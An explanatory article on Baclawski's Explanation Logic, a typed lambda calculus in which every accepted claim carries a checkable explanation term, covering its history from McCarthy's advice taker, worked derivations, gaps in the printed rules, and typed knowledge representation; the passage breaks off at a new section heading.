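# Explanation logics and typed knowledge representation: AI systems that must justify every claim

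## What does it mean for a machine's conclusion to carry its reasons?

Some artificial intelligence systems accept a claim only when it comes with a justification that a program can check. Such a system stores the sentence "Socrates is mortal" together with a formal expression that represents the reason to accept it, and a program can check step by step that the expression supports exactly that sentence. Kenneth Baclawski, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, introduced a logic based on this idea in 2019 and named it Explanation Logic. The idea comes from an old tradition in AI in which people write knowledge down as sentences. Most of today's well-known systems instead use models that engineers fit to data, and the reasons behind such a model's output are much harder to inspect.

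### The basic terms

Symbolic AI represents knowledge as statements in a formal language and draws conclusions by applying rules to them. Its strictest branch is logical AI. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, describes it in *Concepts of Logical AI* (2000). An agent's world, goals and present situation are represented by sentences in logic, and the agent decides what to do by inferring that some action suits its goals.

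An example makes the other terms easier to learn. Suppose a bank uses a program to decide on loans, and Ann applies for one.

A knowledge base stores statements in a formal language, and a program draws conclusions from them. The bank's might contain "Ann's monthly income is 2,000 euros". An ontology is a formal account of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them, for example "every mortgage is a loan, and every loan has a borrower". Romanenko et al. (2022) repeat a common definition from the early 1990s, "formal and explicit specification of shared conceptualizations". The conceptualizations need to be shared because two departments of the bank can misread each other's data if one uses "income" to mean income before tax and the other uses it to mean income after tax.

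An axiom is a statement that the system accepts without proof, such as "the bank refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income". A theory is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them. If Ann's debt payments exceed 40% of her income, her refusal is part of the bank's theory, even if nobody has derived it yet.

A theorem prover derives a conclusion by searching for a proof. To determine whether the bank must refuse Ann, it tries combinations of axioms until one yields the answer. A proof checker only verifies that each line of a finished proof follows from earlier ones. The distinction matters because a prover can be opaque. Baclawski (2019), in *Proof as Explanation and Narrative*, warns that a prover may be a "black box" that shows no details, or shows them in a notation that nobody else can easily verify.

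A statistical model is a program whose output depends on numbers fitted to data by a training procedure. A credit-scoring model fitted to 100,000 past loans might give Ann a 31% chance of default. Large language models are also statistical models, fitted to vast amounts of text. Neither kind of model has to contain an axiom about debt and income.

### From the advice taker to the Ontology Summit

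The proposal to let a program reason from explicit sentences about everyday life goes back to a talk that McCarthy gave at Teddington, England, in December 1958. The proceedings came out in 1959, according to a historical bibliography's entry for *Programs with Common Sense*, which also quotes McCarthy's website calling it "probably the first paper on logical AI". (McCarthy's own reprint gives the year as 1960.)

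McCarthy (1960), in *Programs with Common Sense*, proposed a program called the advice taker. Earlier programs, such as the Logic Theory Machine of Newell, Simon and Shaw, worked on formal systems, but their search methods were written into the program code. McCarthy wanted to express these methods as sentences, as far as possible, so that a person could improve the program's behaviour by telling it things. He defined a program as having common sense if it automatically deduces "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what it is told and what it already knows.

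His worked example is a trip to the airport. The speaker is at a desk, the desk and the car are at home, and home and the airport are in the same county. One premise makes "at" transitive, so whatever is at the desk is also at home. Others make the home walkable and the county drivable, and link walking and driving to where one ends up. The goal is another premise, *want(at(I, airport))*. The advice taker should deduce from these premises that the speaker can walk to the car and then drive to the airport, and that doing so achieves the goal. The last line of the deduction is *do(go(desk, car, walking))*, and deducing it triggers the action.

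Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician in the audience, was scathing. He objected that if "at" means something like physical nearness, it cannot be transitive, because then everything would be near everything. He also complained that the argument ignored the time of the flight and the chance that a taxi might be cheaper, and he asked how a machine with millions of facts in memory would pick out the few that matter. McCarthy answered that "at" stood only for the relation between a place and a part of it, and that he had simplified on purpose. He conceded that practical problems would need a more complex model, but thought the simple one already raised the conceptual difficulties. Picking out the relevant facts remained a problem, and it became a pressing one for Cyc, a project that began in the 1980s to encode everyday knowledge on a large scale.

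Bar-Hillel could point to the exact premise he rejected, which is a strength of McCarthy's method even if one takes the exchange as a defeat for his example.

Sixty years later the Ontolog Forum, a community of people who build ontologies, devoted its annual Ontology Summit to explanation. The organisers drew on an explainable AI programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. They defined an explanation as the answer to the question "Why?", along with the answers to follow-up questions such as "Where do I go from here?". *Ontology Summit 2019* (2019) records that the meetings ran from November 2018 to May 2019, with 18 invited speakers and five tracks on commonsense, narrative, explainable AI, explanation in finance, and explanation in medicine. On 23 January Michael Grüninger of the University of Toronto presented his ontologies for everyday physical tasks, part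 of a strategy of building large theories from reusable modules. Baclawski presented Explanation Logic a week later.

Ten of the summit's participants wrote up the results in a communiqué in the journal *Applied Ontology* (Baclawski, Bennett and colleagues, 2020). They complain that systems mostly handle explanation unsystematically, if at all, although the law requires it in some domains, such as financial services. The communiqué reports on talks and discussions, so it offers informed opinion rather than experimental evidence.

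### Four things called an explanation

Benjamin Grosof's talk, given in the same session as Grüninger's, did the most to clarify the word "explanation". Grosof called deductive proof in a formal knowledge representation the "gold standard" of explanation. Ontolog Forum's *Commonsense and Explanation (Preliminary Synthesis)* adds that proof has this rank "in a narrow, logical sense". I read this as a claim about rigour, meaning that a complete proof leaves no step between the premises and the conclusion for the reader to take on trust.

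Calling proof the "gold standard" does not mean that people find proofs easy to read. Gary Berg-Cross, who co-chaired the commonsense track, wrote an outline for Ontolog Forum's *Ontology Summit 2019 Synthesis Session 1* (2019) that lists proof along with, among other things, causal models, the source of a rule, summaries, and fit to the user's knowledge and goals. Baclawski's slides put causal relationships beside proof under the "gold standard" heading, so the participants did not all agree on what belonged there. Grosof also had a stake in the matter as a founder of Coherent Knowledge, whose software generates explanations from proofs.

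Four of the things on such lists are easy to confuse, and the bank's refusal of Ann keeps them apart. Say that she pays 900 euros a month on existing debts. A formal proof of the refusal then runs as follows:

1. For every *x*, if *debt(x)* > 0.4 × *income(x)*, then *refuse(x)*. (axiom)
2. *debt(Ann)* = 900. (premise)
3. *income(Ann)* = 2000. (premise)
4. 900 > 0.4 × 2000 = 800. (from 2 and 3, by arithmetic)
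5. *refuse(Ann)*. (from 1 and 4)

A causal account identifies what made the difference. Ann bought a car on credit in March, at 250 euros a month. Without the car she would be paying 650, which is under the limit of 800, and the bank would not have refused her under this rule. The car does not appear in the proof. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the proof or the causal account should be called an explanation. *Toward a formal pragmatics of explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) describes both Hempel and Oppenheim's 1948 model, which explains an observation by deriving it from laws, and later accounts that trace causal processes. Everyday usage leans towards causes. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) assumes that "why" and "because" communicate relations of dependence, typically causal ones.

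A valid proof can show that a conclusion is true without explaining why. Suppose the debt rule is the bank's only ground for refusal. Then one can validly prove from Ann's income and the bank's refusal of Ann that her payments exceed 800 euros, even though the refusal did not cause her debts.

Provenance is a record of where a fact came from. The figure of 900 might come from line 14 of a credit agency's report, and the 40% rule from a page of the bank's lending policy. The Ontolog Forum's synthesis gives the example of a fact F41 that comes from document D73, section 22, line 18. With a record like this, Ann can look up the entry and contest it, but she cannot learn how the bank got from the entry to a refusal.

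A trace lists the steps that the program took. The program opened Ann's record, tried eleven rules that did not apply, tried the debt rule, did the arithmetic and wrote "refuse". The eleven failures belong in the trace but not in the proof, and a program that tried the rules in another order would leave a different trace for the same proof. The textbook section *Knowledge Representation Issues* illustrates this difference with a program that reasons about electrical wiring. A user who asks "how" gets the rule behind a conclusion, and can keep asking until the program reaches a fact that someone gave it. The user doesn't need to know anything about the actual computation. Many expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that applied hand-written rules to tasks such as diagnosis, offered a record of the rules they had fired as their "explanation facility". That record showed how the system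 got its answer, but often not why anyone should accept the rules.

### Four tests for a reason

During Grosof's talk, a participant, Todd Schneider, asked in the chat whether people were assuming that an explanation is sufficient evidence for its own correctness (Ontolog Forum, *Ontology Summit 2019 Commonsense Session 1*, 2019). The answer depends on what one requires of a reason. Four tests are useful here, and a reason can pass any one of them and fail another.

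A reason is *checkable* if a machine can verify each of its steps, as it can with Ann's five-line proof. But if the credit agency has confused her with another woman of the same name, and she really pays 300 euros a month, every step is still valid even though the bank has refused the wrong person. In their MIT lecture slides, *Representations for KBS*, Shrobe and Koile (2005) write that logic "preserves truth" but is "not a guarantee of correct answers". McCarthy had acknowledged this at Teddington, where he described the advice taker's logic as faultless in intention "although its premises cannot be guaranteed".

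The mistaken proof lacks grounding. A reason is *grounded* if something outside the system warrants its premises, such as a payslip, a measurement or a competent witness. Provenance helps by showing where to look, but a citation of line 14 establishes only that the agency printed the figure. A grounded reason may still not be checkable. If the bank sends Ann an accurate credit report with the note "refused on the basis of the attached", the premises may be beyond dispute, but she can't check how the bank got from them to the refusal because the note leaves that step out.

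A reason is *faithful* if the system actually used it to reach its conclusion. If the bank replaced its rules with a neural network, a statistical model made of many layers of simple numerical units, and printed out every multiplication behind Ann's score, the printout would be faithful. Another computer could repeat the sums, but Ann could not use them. John Sowa, who opened the summit, described what machine-learning systems learn as "a maze of numbers that have no words of any kind", in the notes collected for Ontolog Forum's *Ontology Summit 2019 Communiqué* (2019). In the same notes, Berg-Cross and his co-chair Torsten Hahmann warn that rule-based symbolic systems also became so complex that people had trouble following the trace.

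The printout fails the last test. A reason is *intelligible* if its intended reader can follow and use it. This is the only one of the four tests whose result depends on the reader. An auditor may be satisfied with the five-line proof when Ann wants to hear about the car. Designers are not always good judges of intelligibility. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) observes that most work on explainable AI relies on the researchers' own intuition of what a good explanation is.

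Intelligibility is also the easiest test to pass dishonestly or by accident. Grosof's talk covered a technique called "model the model", in which engineers train a small decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to imitate a neural network. The tree might clearly attribute Ann's refusal to debts over 40% of her income and less than two years at her address. But the network made the decision, possibly on other grounds, even if the tree's results match the network's for nearly every applicant. Ann could reduce her debts below the limit, apply again, and be refused again for a reason nobody has shown her.

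## How does Explanation Logic turn an explanation into a proof that can be checked?

The reason Ann got from the small decision tree had played no part in the bank's decision. In Explanation Logic, the reason comes first, and whether the claim is accepted depends on it. Baclawski says that people normally find a proof and presume it will serve as an explanation. He proposes instead to build the explanation from the start, in a form strict enough that the finished explanation is also a proof.

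He had mathematicians in mind as much as machines. In the chat log of the summit's closing symposium (Ontolog Forum, *Ontology Summit 2019 Symposium Session 1*, 2019), he remarked that published proofs are far from complete and are meant to convince other specialists that a theorem is probably true. People could usually expand such an argument into a rigorous proof, but it is hard work and they rarely do it.

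When Mark Underwood, one of the organisers, asked during the January talk whether Explanation Logic was an established discipline, Baclawski replied that the term was "just a pedagogical device" for that talk and that the system was really a typed lambda calculus (Ontolog Forum, *Ontology Summit 2019 Narrative Theory and Explanation Session 1*, 2019). A lambda calculus is a notation for functions with rules for applying them. In a typed one, every expression has a type, a category that limits what it can be combined with. Baclawski calls his version XΛ for short.

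### The notation

A traditional logic needs a language for statements, a way to assert axioms and rules, and a mechanism that determines whether a statement is true. Baclawski keeps the language and axioms but replaces the mechanism. For each statement S, he introduces Ex(S), the collection of explanations of why one should accept S. The task is then to construct a member of Ex(S).

The notation *e : C* means that *e* is a member of the collection *C*. When *C* is a collection of explanations, *e* is an explanation term, a formal expression that stands for a reason and whose type is the statement it supports. XΛ starts with one built-in entity, **Collection**, the collection of all collections, which is not a member of itself.

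A function has a domain and a body. Baclawski writes *[x:D] B* for the function that takes any *x* in *D* and returns *B*. The function *[x:Thing] x* takes a thing and returns the same thing. To apply a function one writes the argument after it, and to work out the result one replaces *x* in the body by the argument:

```
(([x:Thing] x) Socrates)  =  Socrates
```

This replacement is called reduction. Two terms are equivalent if they can be reduced to the same term. *C → D* is the collection of all functions from *C* to *D*.

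### Why Socrates is mortal, step by step

The classical syllogism needs six declarations:

```
Thing            :  Collection
Socrates         :  Thing
Man              :  Thing → Collection
Mortal           :  Thing → Collection
Socrates_is_man  :  (Man Socrates)
man_is_mortal    :  [x:Thing] (Man x) → (Mortal x)
```

In XΛ, a predicate such as *Man* or *Mortal* takes a thing and returns a collection of explanations, whereas a predicate in ordinary logic returns true or false. The members of *(Man Socrates)* are the explanations for why Socrates is a man. *(Man Socrates)* therefore represents the sentence "Socrates is a man", and its member *Socrates_is_man* is a reason to accept that sentence.

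Similarly, an explanation of why S implies T is a function that turns any explanation of S into an explanation of T. Baclawski first tries an axiom about Socrates alone, of type *(Man Socrates) → (Mortal Socrates)*, but rejects it as too narrow because the premise should cover every man. The axiom *man_is_mortal* therefore takes a thing *x*, then an explanation of why *x* is a man, and returns an explanation of why *x* is mortal.

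Anyone who wants to explain Socrates's mortality can now give the axiom both of its arguments:

```
(man_is_mortal Socrates Socrates_is_man)
```

In English this is roughly "all men are mortal; take the case of Socrates; he is a man". But it is only a conjecture until someone verifies that the term belongs to *(Mortal Socrates)*. For that, Baclawski defines an operation called *category*, which computes the type of any term. It stands outside the logic, as a tool for talking about terms, and it has three rules:

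```
variable:     category(x)        =  T,   if x has been declared as x : T
function:     category([x:D] B)  =  [x:D] category(B)
application:  category(f a)      =  (category(f) a)
```

For Socrates it is easiest to begin with the axiom alone and add one argument at a time:

```
category(man_is_mortal)                           =  [x:Thing] (Man x) → (Mortal x)
category(man_is_mortal Socrates)                  =  (Man Socrates) → (Mortal Socrates)
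category(man_is_mortal Socrates Socrates_is_man)  =  (Mortal Socrates)
```

The first line looks up the declared type of *man_is_mortal*. The second uses the application rule, and reduction replaces *x* with Socrates. The third uses the application rule again, supplying the argument that the arrow type requires and leaving the type to the right of the arrow. This is the type we wanted, so the term explains why Socrates is mortal. Every step is mechanical, so a short program could carry out all of them.

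XΛ uses the same brackets for a function and for its type, which puzzles readers who know other type theories. For example, the type of *[x:Thing] x* is *[x:Thing] Thing*, which is another way of writing *Thing → Thing*. In general, *C → D* behaves like *[x:C] D* where *x* does not occur in *D*. That is why the last step of the computation could apply an arrow to an argument.

### A proof that Zeus is mortal

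The rules as Baclawski printed them have a hole. The application rule never compares the argument with the domain of the function. Suppose someone adds *Zeus : Thing* and says nothing about whether Zeus is a man. Then take the term *(man_is_mortal Zeus Socrates_is_man)*, which offers the fact that Socrates is a man as the reason why Zeus must die:

```
category(man_is_mortal)                       =  [x:Thing] (Man x) → (Mortal x)
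category(man_is_mortal Zeus)                  =  (Man Zeus) → (Mortal Zeus)
category(man_is_mortal Zeus Socrates_is_man)  =  (Mortal Zeus)
```

Every line follows the printed rules, but the conclusion is unsupported. The fix is to require that, when *f* has the type *[x:D] B*, *(f a)* has a type only if the type of *a* is equivalent to *D*. In the bad term, *(man_is_mortal Zeus)* requires a member of *(Man Zeus)*, but *Socrates_is_man* belongs to *(Man Socrates)*. These types differ and neither reduces any further, so a correct checker rejects the term. The good term passes because the required and supplied types are both *(Man Socrates)*.

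The account of substitution has a similar but smaller omission. Baclawski says to replace every occurrence of *x* in the body. Applied literally to *[x:Thing] ([x:Thing] x)*, this would also replace the *x* that belongs to the inner function, which would then return the wrong result. Implementers know this problem well and solve it by renaming variables.

Neither point is a fair criticism of the logic itself, because Baclawski warned the audience that he had left out technical details for teaching purposes, and he lists checking the type consistency of terms among his prototype's features. Still, the example shows that much depends on a single comparison.

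### Why every statement implies itself

The syllogism used particular classes. To reason about statements in general, XΛ needs a collection of them and a way to pass from a statement to its explanations:

```
Statement  :  Collection
Ex         :  Statement → Collection
⇒          :  Statement → (Statement → Statement)
```

The connective *⇒* builds the statement "S implies T" from S and T, which Baclawski writes with the connective first, as *(⇒ S T)*. The connective takes its arguments one at a time. Given S, it returns a function that takes T and returns the whole statement. Programmers call this currying, after the logician Haskell Curry, though Baclawski traces it to Frege in 1893.

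One would like to say that the explanations of *(⇒ S T)* simply are the functions from *(Ex S)* to *(Ex T)*. Baclawski can't say that, because in XΛ no two collections share a member. He asserts instead that one can pass from either collection to the other, with one axiom for each direction:

```
IAX1  :  [S][T] (Ex (⇒ S T)) → ((Ex S) → (Ex T))      (for using an implication)
IAX2  :  [S][T] ((Ex S) → (Ex T)) → (Ex (⇒ S T))      (for establishing one)
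```

A bare *[S]* is short for *[S:Statement]*. The axioms do not require that going there and back returns the explanation one started with.

Now let R be any statement, and look for an explanation of "R implies R". Baclawski works backwards from the goal. Of the two axioms only *IAX2* yields explanations of implications, so the term must begin *(IAX2 R R ...)*. What is missing is a member of *(Ex R) → (Ex R)*, that is, a function that turns explanations of R into explanations of R. The one that returns its argument unchanged will do, *[x:(Ex R)] x*. With an outer function to cover every R, the whole explanation is

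```
[R:Statement] (IAX2 R R ([x:(Ex R)] x))
```

The check begins with the part that the printed rules skip, the comparison of argument and domain. By the function rule, the type of *[x:(Ex R)] x* is *[x:(Ex R)] (Ex R)*, which is *(Ex R) → (Ex R)*, and this is what *IAX2* requires when both S and T are R. The rest is computation, again with one argument added at a time:

```
category(IAX2)                     =  [S][T] ((Ex S) → (Ex T)) → (Ex (⇒ S T))
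category(IAX2 R)                   =  [T] ((Ex R) → (Ex T)) → (Ex (⇒ R T))
category(IAX2 R R)                 =  ((Ex R) → (Ex R)) → (Ex (⇒ R R))
category(IAX2 R R ([x:(Ex R)] x))  =  (Ex (⇒ R R))
```

By the function rule, the outer function only adds *[R:Statement]* to the front of this type, so the whole term has the type *[R:Statement] (Ex (⇒ R R))*, which was the goal.

Without the comparison, the same method would prove that any statement implies any other. For two unrelated statements P and Q, the printed rules give the term *(IAX2 P Q ([x:(Ex P)] x))* the type *(Ex (⇒ P Q))*. Applying *IAX1* to this term and an explanation of P would then produce an explanation of Q, so one accepted statement would be enough to prove every other. The comparison prevents this because the supplied function returns explanations of P, where *IAX2* requires explanations of Q.

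Baclawski closed the talk with a quiz, and two of its answers are short enough to give here. One task was to derive modus ponens, the rule that takes us from P and "P implies Q" to Q. Most textbooks build the rule into the logic, but in XΛ it is a term like any other:

```
[P][Q] [p:(Ex P)] [i:(Ex (⇒ P Q))] (IAX1 P Q i p)
```

Another was the principle that if P holds, then Q implies P. Its explanation ignores whatever reason there is for Q and hands back the reason for P:

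```
[P][Q] (IAX2 P (⇒ Q P) ([p:(Ex P)] (IAX2 Q P ([q:(Ex Q)] p))))
```

Other forms of reasoning work the same way. Mathematical induction, for instance, is an axiom that takes two arguments, an explanation of why a claim holds for the number one and a function that turns an explanation for any *n* into an explanation for its successor. It returns a function that gives an explanation for every number.

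### When a statement has no explanation

In passing, Baclawski makes a claim that needs more care than it gets: "If a statement has no explanations, then it is false."

If we add *Plato : Thing* to the syllogism, nothing in the theory explains why Plato is a man, since nobody has written an axiom for it. If "has no explanations" means that none can be built from the present axioms, then "Plato is a man" is false until someone adds *Plato_is_man : (Man Plato)*. Some databases deliberately adopt this convention, called the closed-world assumption. It is sensible for a railway timetable, where a train that isn't listed doesn't run, but it would be a poor rule for the bank, which would have to treat "Ann has a second job" as false because no one had asked her.

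To refute a statement, as opposed to failing to support it, one has to construct something. The slides leave negation undefined, but the usual definition in this tradition carries over easily. Consider the type *[G:Statement] (Ex G)*. A member of it would be a function that produces an explanation of any statement whatever, so it stands for absurdity. A refutation of S is then a term of this type:

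```
(Ex S) → ([G:Statement] (Ex G))
```

A refutation of S shows that any reason for S would also yield a reason for everything. A checker can verify a refutation like any other explanation, but when a reason is merely absent, it has nothing to check. In the small theory, neither "Plato is a man" nor its refutation has a term, so both would be false under the quoted rule.

Baclawski is right if Ex(S) is read as containing every possible explanation, whether or not anyone can write it down today. If that collection is empty, a function out of it has no cases to handle, so the function exists trivially and S is refuted. I suspect he meant this, because he compares Ex, which picks out the true statements, with *Man*, which picks out the men. But a system only has terms to work with. To know that Ex(S) is empty, it must reason about all possible terms at once, and for a logic as expressive as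 XΛ, no program can decide for every statement S whether Ex(S) is empty.

The definition of negation also determines how close Explanation Logic is to classical logic, the logic in most textbooks. Baclawski took his quiz from Łukasiewicz's three axioms for propositional logic but dropped the third because it uses negation. The third axiom is that if not-P implies not-Q, then Q implies P. With negation defined as above, it has no explanation term unless we add an axiom to supply one. The reason is clearest when Q is already established, because the third axiom then turns a proof that P cannot be refuted into an explanation of P. Classical logic treats the two as equivalent, but knowing that P cannot be refuted doesn't give you a reason for P.

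### What an axiom's explanation contains

An axiom in XΛ only asserts that some collection has a member and gives that member a name. The name *Socrates_is_man* helps people, but verification would run the same way with *a17 : (Man Socrates)*. Baclawski recommends adding a citation or rationale to each axiom to answer the question "Why?", and his prototype can store such notes, but none of the type rules refers to them.

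So a careless or dishonest author can write

```
a18  :  [S:Statement] (Ex S)      (source: lending policy, page 4)
```

and from then on *(a18 S)* is a formally correct explanation of any S, including the statement that the bank must refuse Ann. The checker would not report an error, because there isn't one in the derivation. The type of *a18* is the absurdity type from the refutation above, and an author who wanted to hide it could spread the same effect over several harmless-looking axioms.

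In the chat, Ravi Sharma raised an everyday version of this worry, asking Baclawski where the "why" is in the step from man to mortal, unless we already know from experience that all men are mortal. According to Ontolog Forum, Baclawski answered that the example explained only why Socrates is mortal. He said that why all men are mortal is a follow-up question, and one could develop an answer in the same way, but the parties must eventually accept some assumptions "if communication is to be possible at all".

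I think this answer is correct, and it limits what the logic can offer. XΛ makes reasons checkable and moves every unsupported assumption into a list of axioms, where people can find it and object to it, much as Bar-Hillel objected to McCarthy's premise about "at". The type rules cannot establish whether those axioms are grounded.

Faithfulness also requires the system to check the term before accepting the claim. Otherwise, the term isn't the system's actual reason. If a loan officer refuses Ann on a hunch and a colleague later writes a valid XΛ term for the refusal, the term can be checked, but it isn't why the officer refused her.

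### Where the idea comes from

This approach is commonly called "propositions as types". In his slides, Baclawski credits it to many people who developed it independently, and he lists Kolmogorov (1932), Heyting (1934), Curry and Feys (1958) and de Bruijn (1967).

Arend Heyting and Andrei Kolmogorov interpreted intuitionistic logic, a logic for mathematicians who hold that asserting something means having a proof of it. For Heyting, a proof of "A implies B" is a method that converts any proof of A into a proof of B. Kolmogorov treated statements as problems, and solving "A implies B" meant showing how a solution of A would give a solution of B. *IAX1* and *IAX2* express the same idea in XΛ's notation.

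Haskell Curry came to the correspondence from the theory of functions. He noticed that the types of two basic functions, one that ignores its second argument and one that distributes an argument over two others, have the same form as two standard axioms of implication, which are the first two axioms in Baclawski's quiz. In notes he circulated in 1969 and published in 1980, William Howard extended the correspondence to statements containing "every" and "some". An axiom such as *man_is_mortal*, which begins with "for every thing *x*", needs that extension.

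At about the same time, Nicolaas de Bruijn put the idea to practical use in Eindhoven with Automath, a language for writing mathematics as typed terms that a computer could check. In the 1970s, L. S. van Benthem Jutting used it to check a whole textbook, Landau's *Foundations of Analysis*. Automath also used the same kind of bracket for functions and for their types, as XΛ does.

The closest relative of Baclawski's second example is LF, the logical framework that Robert Harper, Furio Honsell and Gordon Plotkin introduced in 1987. In LF one describes a logic by declaring its formulas as one type and, for each formula, the type of its proofs. *Statement* and *Ex* do precisely this. Since the logic under study lives in the declarations, the same checker serves for many logics, and Baclawski claims this property for XΛ as well. Twelf, a system from the late 1990s, implements LF, and the acknowledgements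 in his slides include Andrew Appel's hints on proving theorems in it. (Justification logic, which writes the reason into the formula itself, belongs to a different line of work.)

The tradition continues in Nordvall Forsberg and McKinna's *31st International Conference on Types for Proofs and Programs (TYPES 2025)*, which collects papers from a long-running series of meetings on type theory and computer-assisted reasoning. Like Baclawski, Mendler and Scheele apply type theory to stored knowledge. Their *Towards a Simply Typed CALculus for Semantic Knowledge Bases* uses a constructive version of a description logic, a kind of logic for writing ontologies, as a type system for programs that compute with a knowledge base.

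### Keeping the trusted part small

De Bruijn's work led to a design principle that logicians call the de Bruijn criterion. Finding a proof may take a huge and complicated program, a person with a good idea, or luck, but a much simpler program can check it. The method of finding a proof can therefore be as complicated as necessary, as long as it produces a complete proof and we trust only a checker small enough for people to read and understand.

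Checking the proof separately keeps the prover's mistakes out of the result. A buggy prover that proposes *(man_is_mortal Zeus Socrates_is_man)* wastes time, but the checker rejects the term. The same protection applies to provers whose workings nobody can follow, the "black box" provers Baclawski complained about. A user still has to trust the axioms, the checker's code and the machine it runs on, and confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means.

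XΛ suits the principle well because its checker needs only the three type rules, the comparison of argument and domain, correct substitution, and a test for equivalence. I would guess that one person could read such a checker in an afternoon. The Zeus example shows why someone has to read it, since a checker missing one comparison would certify anything.

The equivalence test works only if reduction stops, because the checker compares two types by reducing both and comparing the results. Baclawski lists several good properties of XΛ, including that the order of reductions doesn't affect the final result, that reducing a term doesn't change its type, and that each term has only one type. He doesn't list a guarantee that reduction always ends. He says that XΛ has the same properties as the pure type systems, a closely related and well-studied family of typed lambda calculi, but only some of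 those systems have this guarantee.

A related gap is that the slides don't give the type of **Collection**. The same list says that every term has a type and that **Collection** is not a member of itself, so it must have some other type. Excluding it from itself is wise, because Jean-Yves Girard showed in the early 1970s that a type theory can become inconsistent if the type of all types belongs to itself. A full definition of XΛ would have to specify what stands above **Collection** and prove the listed properties, which the slides also leave unproved.

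### Filling in the gaps, and the prototype

Explanation terms get tedious to write, because they repeat information that the context already determines. Baclawski's remedy is term reconstruction. The author writes question marks and the system works out what they stand for. The explanation of "R implies R" shrinks to

```
[R] (IAX2 ? ? ([x] x))
```

The main technique is unification, which finds values that make two expressions match. The goal is *(Ex (⇒ R R))* and *IAX2* produces *(Ex (⇒ S T))*, so S and T must both be R, which determines the type of *x*.

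Baclawski says the system could also complete *(man_is_mortal ? ?)*. Matching *(Mortal ?)* against the goal *(Mortal Socrates)* shows that the first gap is Socrates and that the second must be a member of *(Man Socrates)*, but not which member. To find one, the system has to search the declarations until it reaches *Socrates_is_man*. This search is a small case of theorem proving, which Baclawski rightly calls much harder than reconstruction. The added difficulty doesn't matter with one relevant axiom, but it could in a large knowledge base. The search doesn't make the result less reliable, because the checker can verify the completed term from scratch.

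He adds that a good proof checker can fill in 80% or more of an explanation. The slides include no measurement to support this figure, so it is best taken as an experienced user's estimate.

The prototype is called BMOS, for Baclawski's Modular Ontology System. Baclawski built it mainly to support constructing ontologies from components, rather than for explanation, and it can join several theories into one. He says it also checks types and explanations, tests terms for equivalence, reconstructs missing terms and records where each assertion came from. It can save theories in XML, JSON or a human-readable form, and it runs as a web service with a repository. He described turning explanation terms into readable narrative as "still in the early stages".

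### What became of XΛ

Since the talk, there appears to be no public record of a paper that defines XΛ in full, an evaluation of BMOS or any user other than Baclawski, though the evidence is patchy. According to Ontolog Forum, the summit's working outline a month after the talk had only one entry under its heading for success stories. That entry was ErgoAI, the system that Grosof's company develops, and it had a question mark. Northeastern University's *Ontology Engineering/Data Semantics Publications of Kenneth Paul Baclawski* includes the talk as item 200 of 208, and no other title on the list mentions XΛ or BMOS. The list ends in July 2021 and covers only part of his work, so a later or differently titled publication could exist.

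Anyone can repeat the derivations in this section by hand, and decades of work on Automath, LF and their successors support the general method. But everything specific to the system lacks independent support: the properties that Baclawski lists for XΛ, the performance of BMOS, and any estimate of how the system would handle a theory with thousands of axioms.

Baclawski continued his work on explanation in *Decision Rationales as Models for Explanations* (2020), which developed a reference ontology for the reasons behind decisions. The ontology was intended to let different fields share their techniques for explaining decisions. It provides a vocabulary for describing explanations but no logic for checking them.

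A talk from April 2026, *Introduction to Foundations and Tools* (Baclawski, 2026), comes closer to the old theme. It presents topos theory, a branch of mathematics that allows more than two truth values. XΛ does not appear in it, but one slide is titled "Predicate as Explanation". The example is a selected part of a network of points joined by arrows. Ordinary logic would mark each arrow as in or out of the selection, but here an arrow can have five values. One means that the arrow is in the selection. The other four mean that it is out, and they differ in whether the selection contains both of its end points, only the starting point, only the finishing point, or neither. The value therefore shows whether an excluded arrow could have been selected, because both end points were present, or could not have been, because an end point was missing.

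## What do types add to a knowledge base?

In the XΛ syllogism, Baclawski declared Socrates to be a thing and separately gave a reason why he is a man. If he had written *Socrates : Man* instead, the theory would contain no explanation of why Socrates is a man and no place for one. People who build typed knowledge bases disagree about which style is better. The choice affects what a program can reject before it starts reasoning and what its users can later question.

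### Can the Earth run a marathon?

In untyped first-order logic, every name refers to something in a single domain, and "Socrates is a man" becomes *Man(Socrates)*. A program can reject *Man(Socrates, Earth)* immediately, because *Man* takes only one argument. But *RunsMarathon(Earth)* is a well-formed formula, so the program searches for a proof. If the axioms don't settle the question, the search may never end. Someone can add axioms that only people run marathons and that the Earth is not a person. The program then answers "no", but it has to infer this, and it gives the same answer about a man who doesn't run marathons.

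The philosopher Fred Sommers wanted to distinguish these two cases. In 1963 he proposed that two objects have the same type if one can apply the same predicates to both "truly or falsely but not absurdly", as *Commonsense Knowledge, Ontology and Ordinary Language* (2008) recounts. *Logical Semantics and Commonsense Knowledge* (2018) arranges some predicates by the types of object they can apply to. We can call anything old, but only physical objects heavy, only living things hungry and only humans articulate. "The Earth is heavy" is therefore true or false, while "the Earth is hungry" is neither.

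Many-sorted logic builds this idea into the language. It divides the domain into sorts, and each predicate has a declaration of the sorts it accepts:

```
Socrates      :  Man
Earth         :  Planet
Man           <  Person                (every man is a person)
RunsMarathon  :  Person → Statement
```

The program looks up *Earth*, finds that planets are not a kind of person, and rejects the question without any inference.

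In dependent type theory, the family of systems to which XΛ belongs, a type can also mention particular objects. Suppose that asking for a runner's finishing time requires proof of entry in that race:

```
Entry        :  Person → Race → Collection
finish_time  :  [p:Person] [r:Race] (Entry p r) → Duration
ann_berlin   :  (Entry Ann Berlin)
```

The query *(finish_time Ann Boston ann_berlin)* fails because *finish_time* needs an entry for Boston here, and *ann_berlin* is an entry for Berlin. Sorts alone would not catch this mistake, since Ann is a person and Boston is a race. The checker catches it by comparing the argument with the domain, as it did with the bad proof about Zeus.

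These checks can come first because type checking always finishes. Chatzikyriakidis and Luo (2017), in *On the Interpretation of Common Nouns*, contrast type checking with deciding whether a formula is true, which no program can do in every case. Their example of a type mismatch is "The television ate the cake", where the verb requires an animal as its subject. One can't freely form unions and intersections of types, as one can with sets, because that would make type checking undecidable.

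However, a typed language rejects nonsense only if an author writes type declarations strict enough to exclude it. If someone adds *RunsMarathon : Thing → Collection* to Baclawski's syllogism, the question about the Earth is well formed again, even though XΛ can express the stricter declaration.

### Schubert's steamroller

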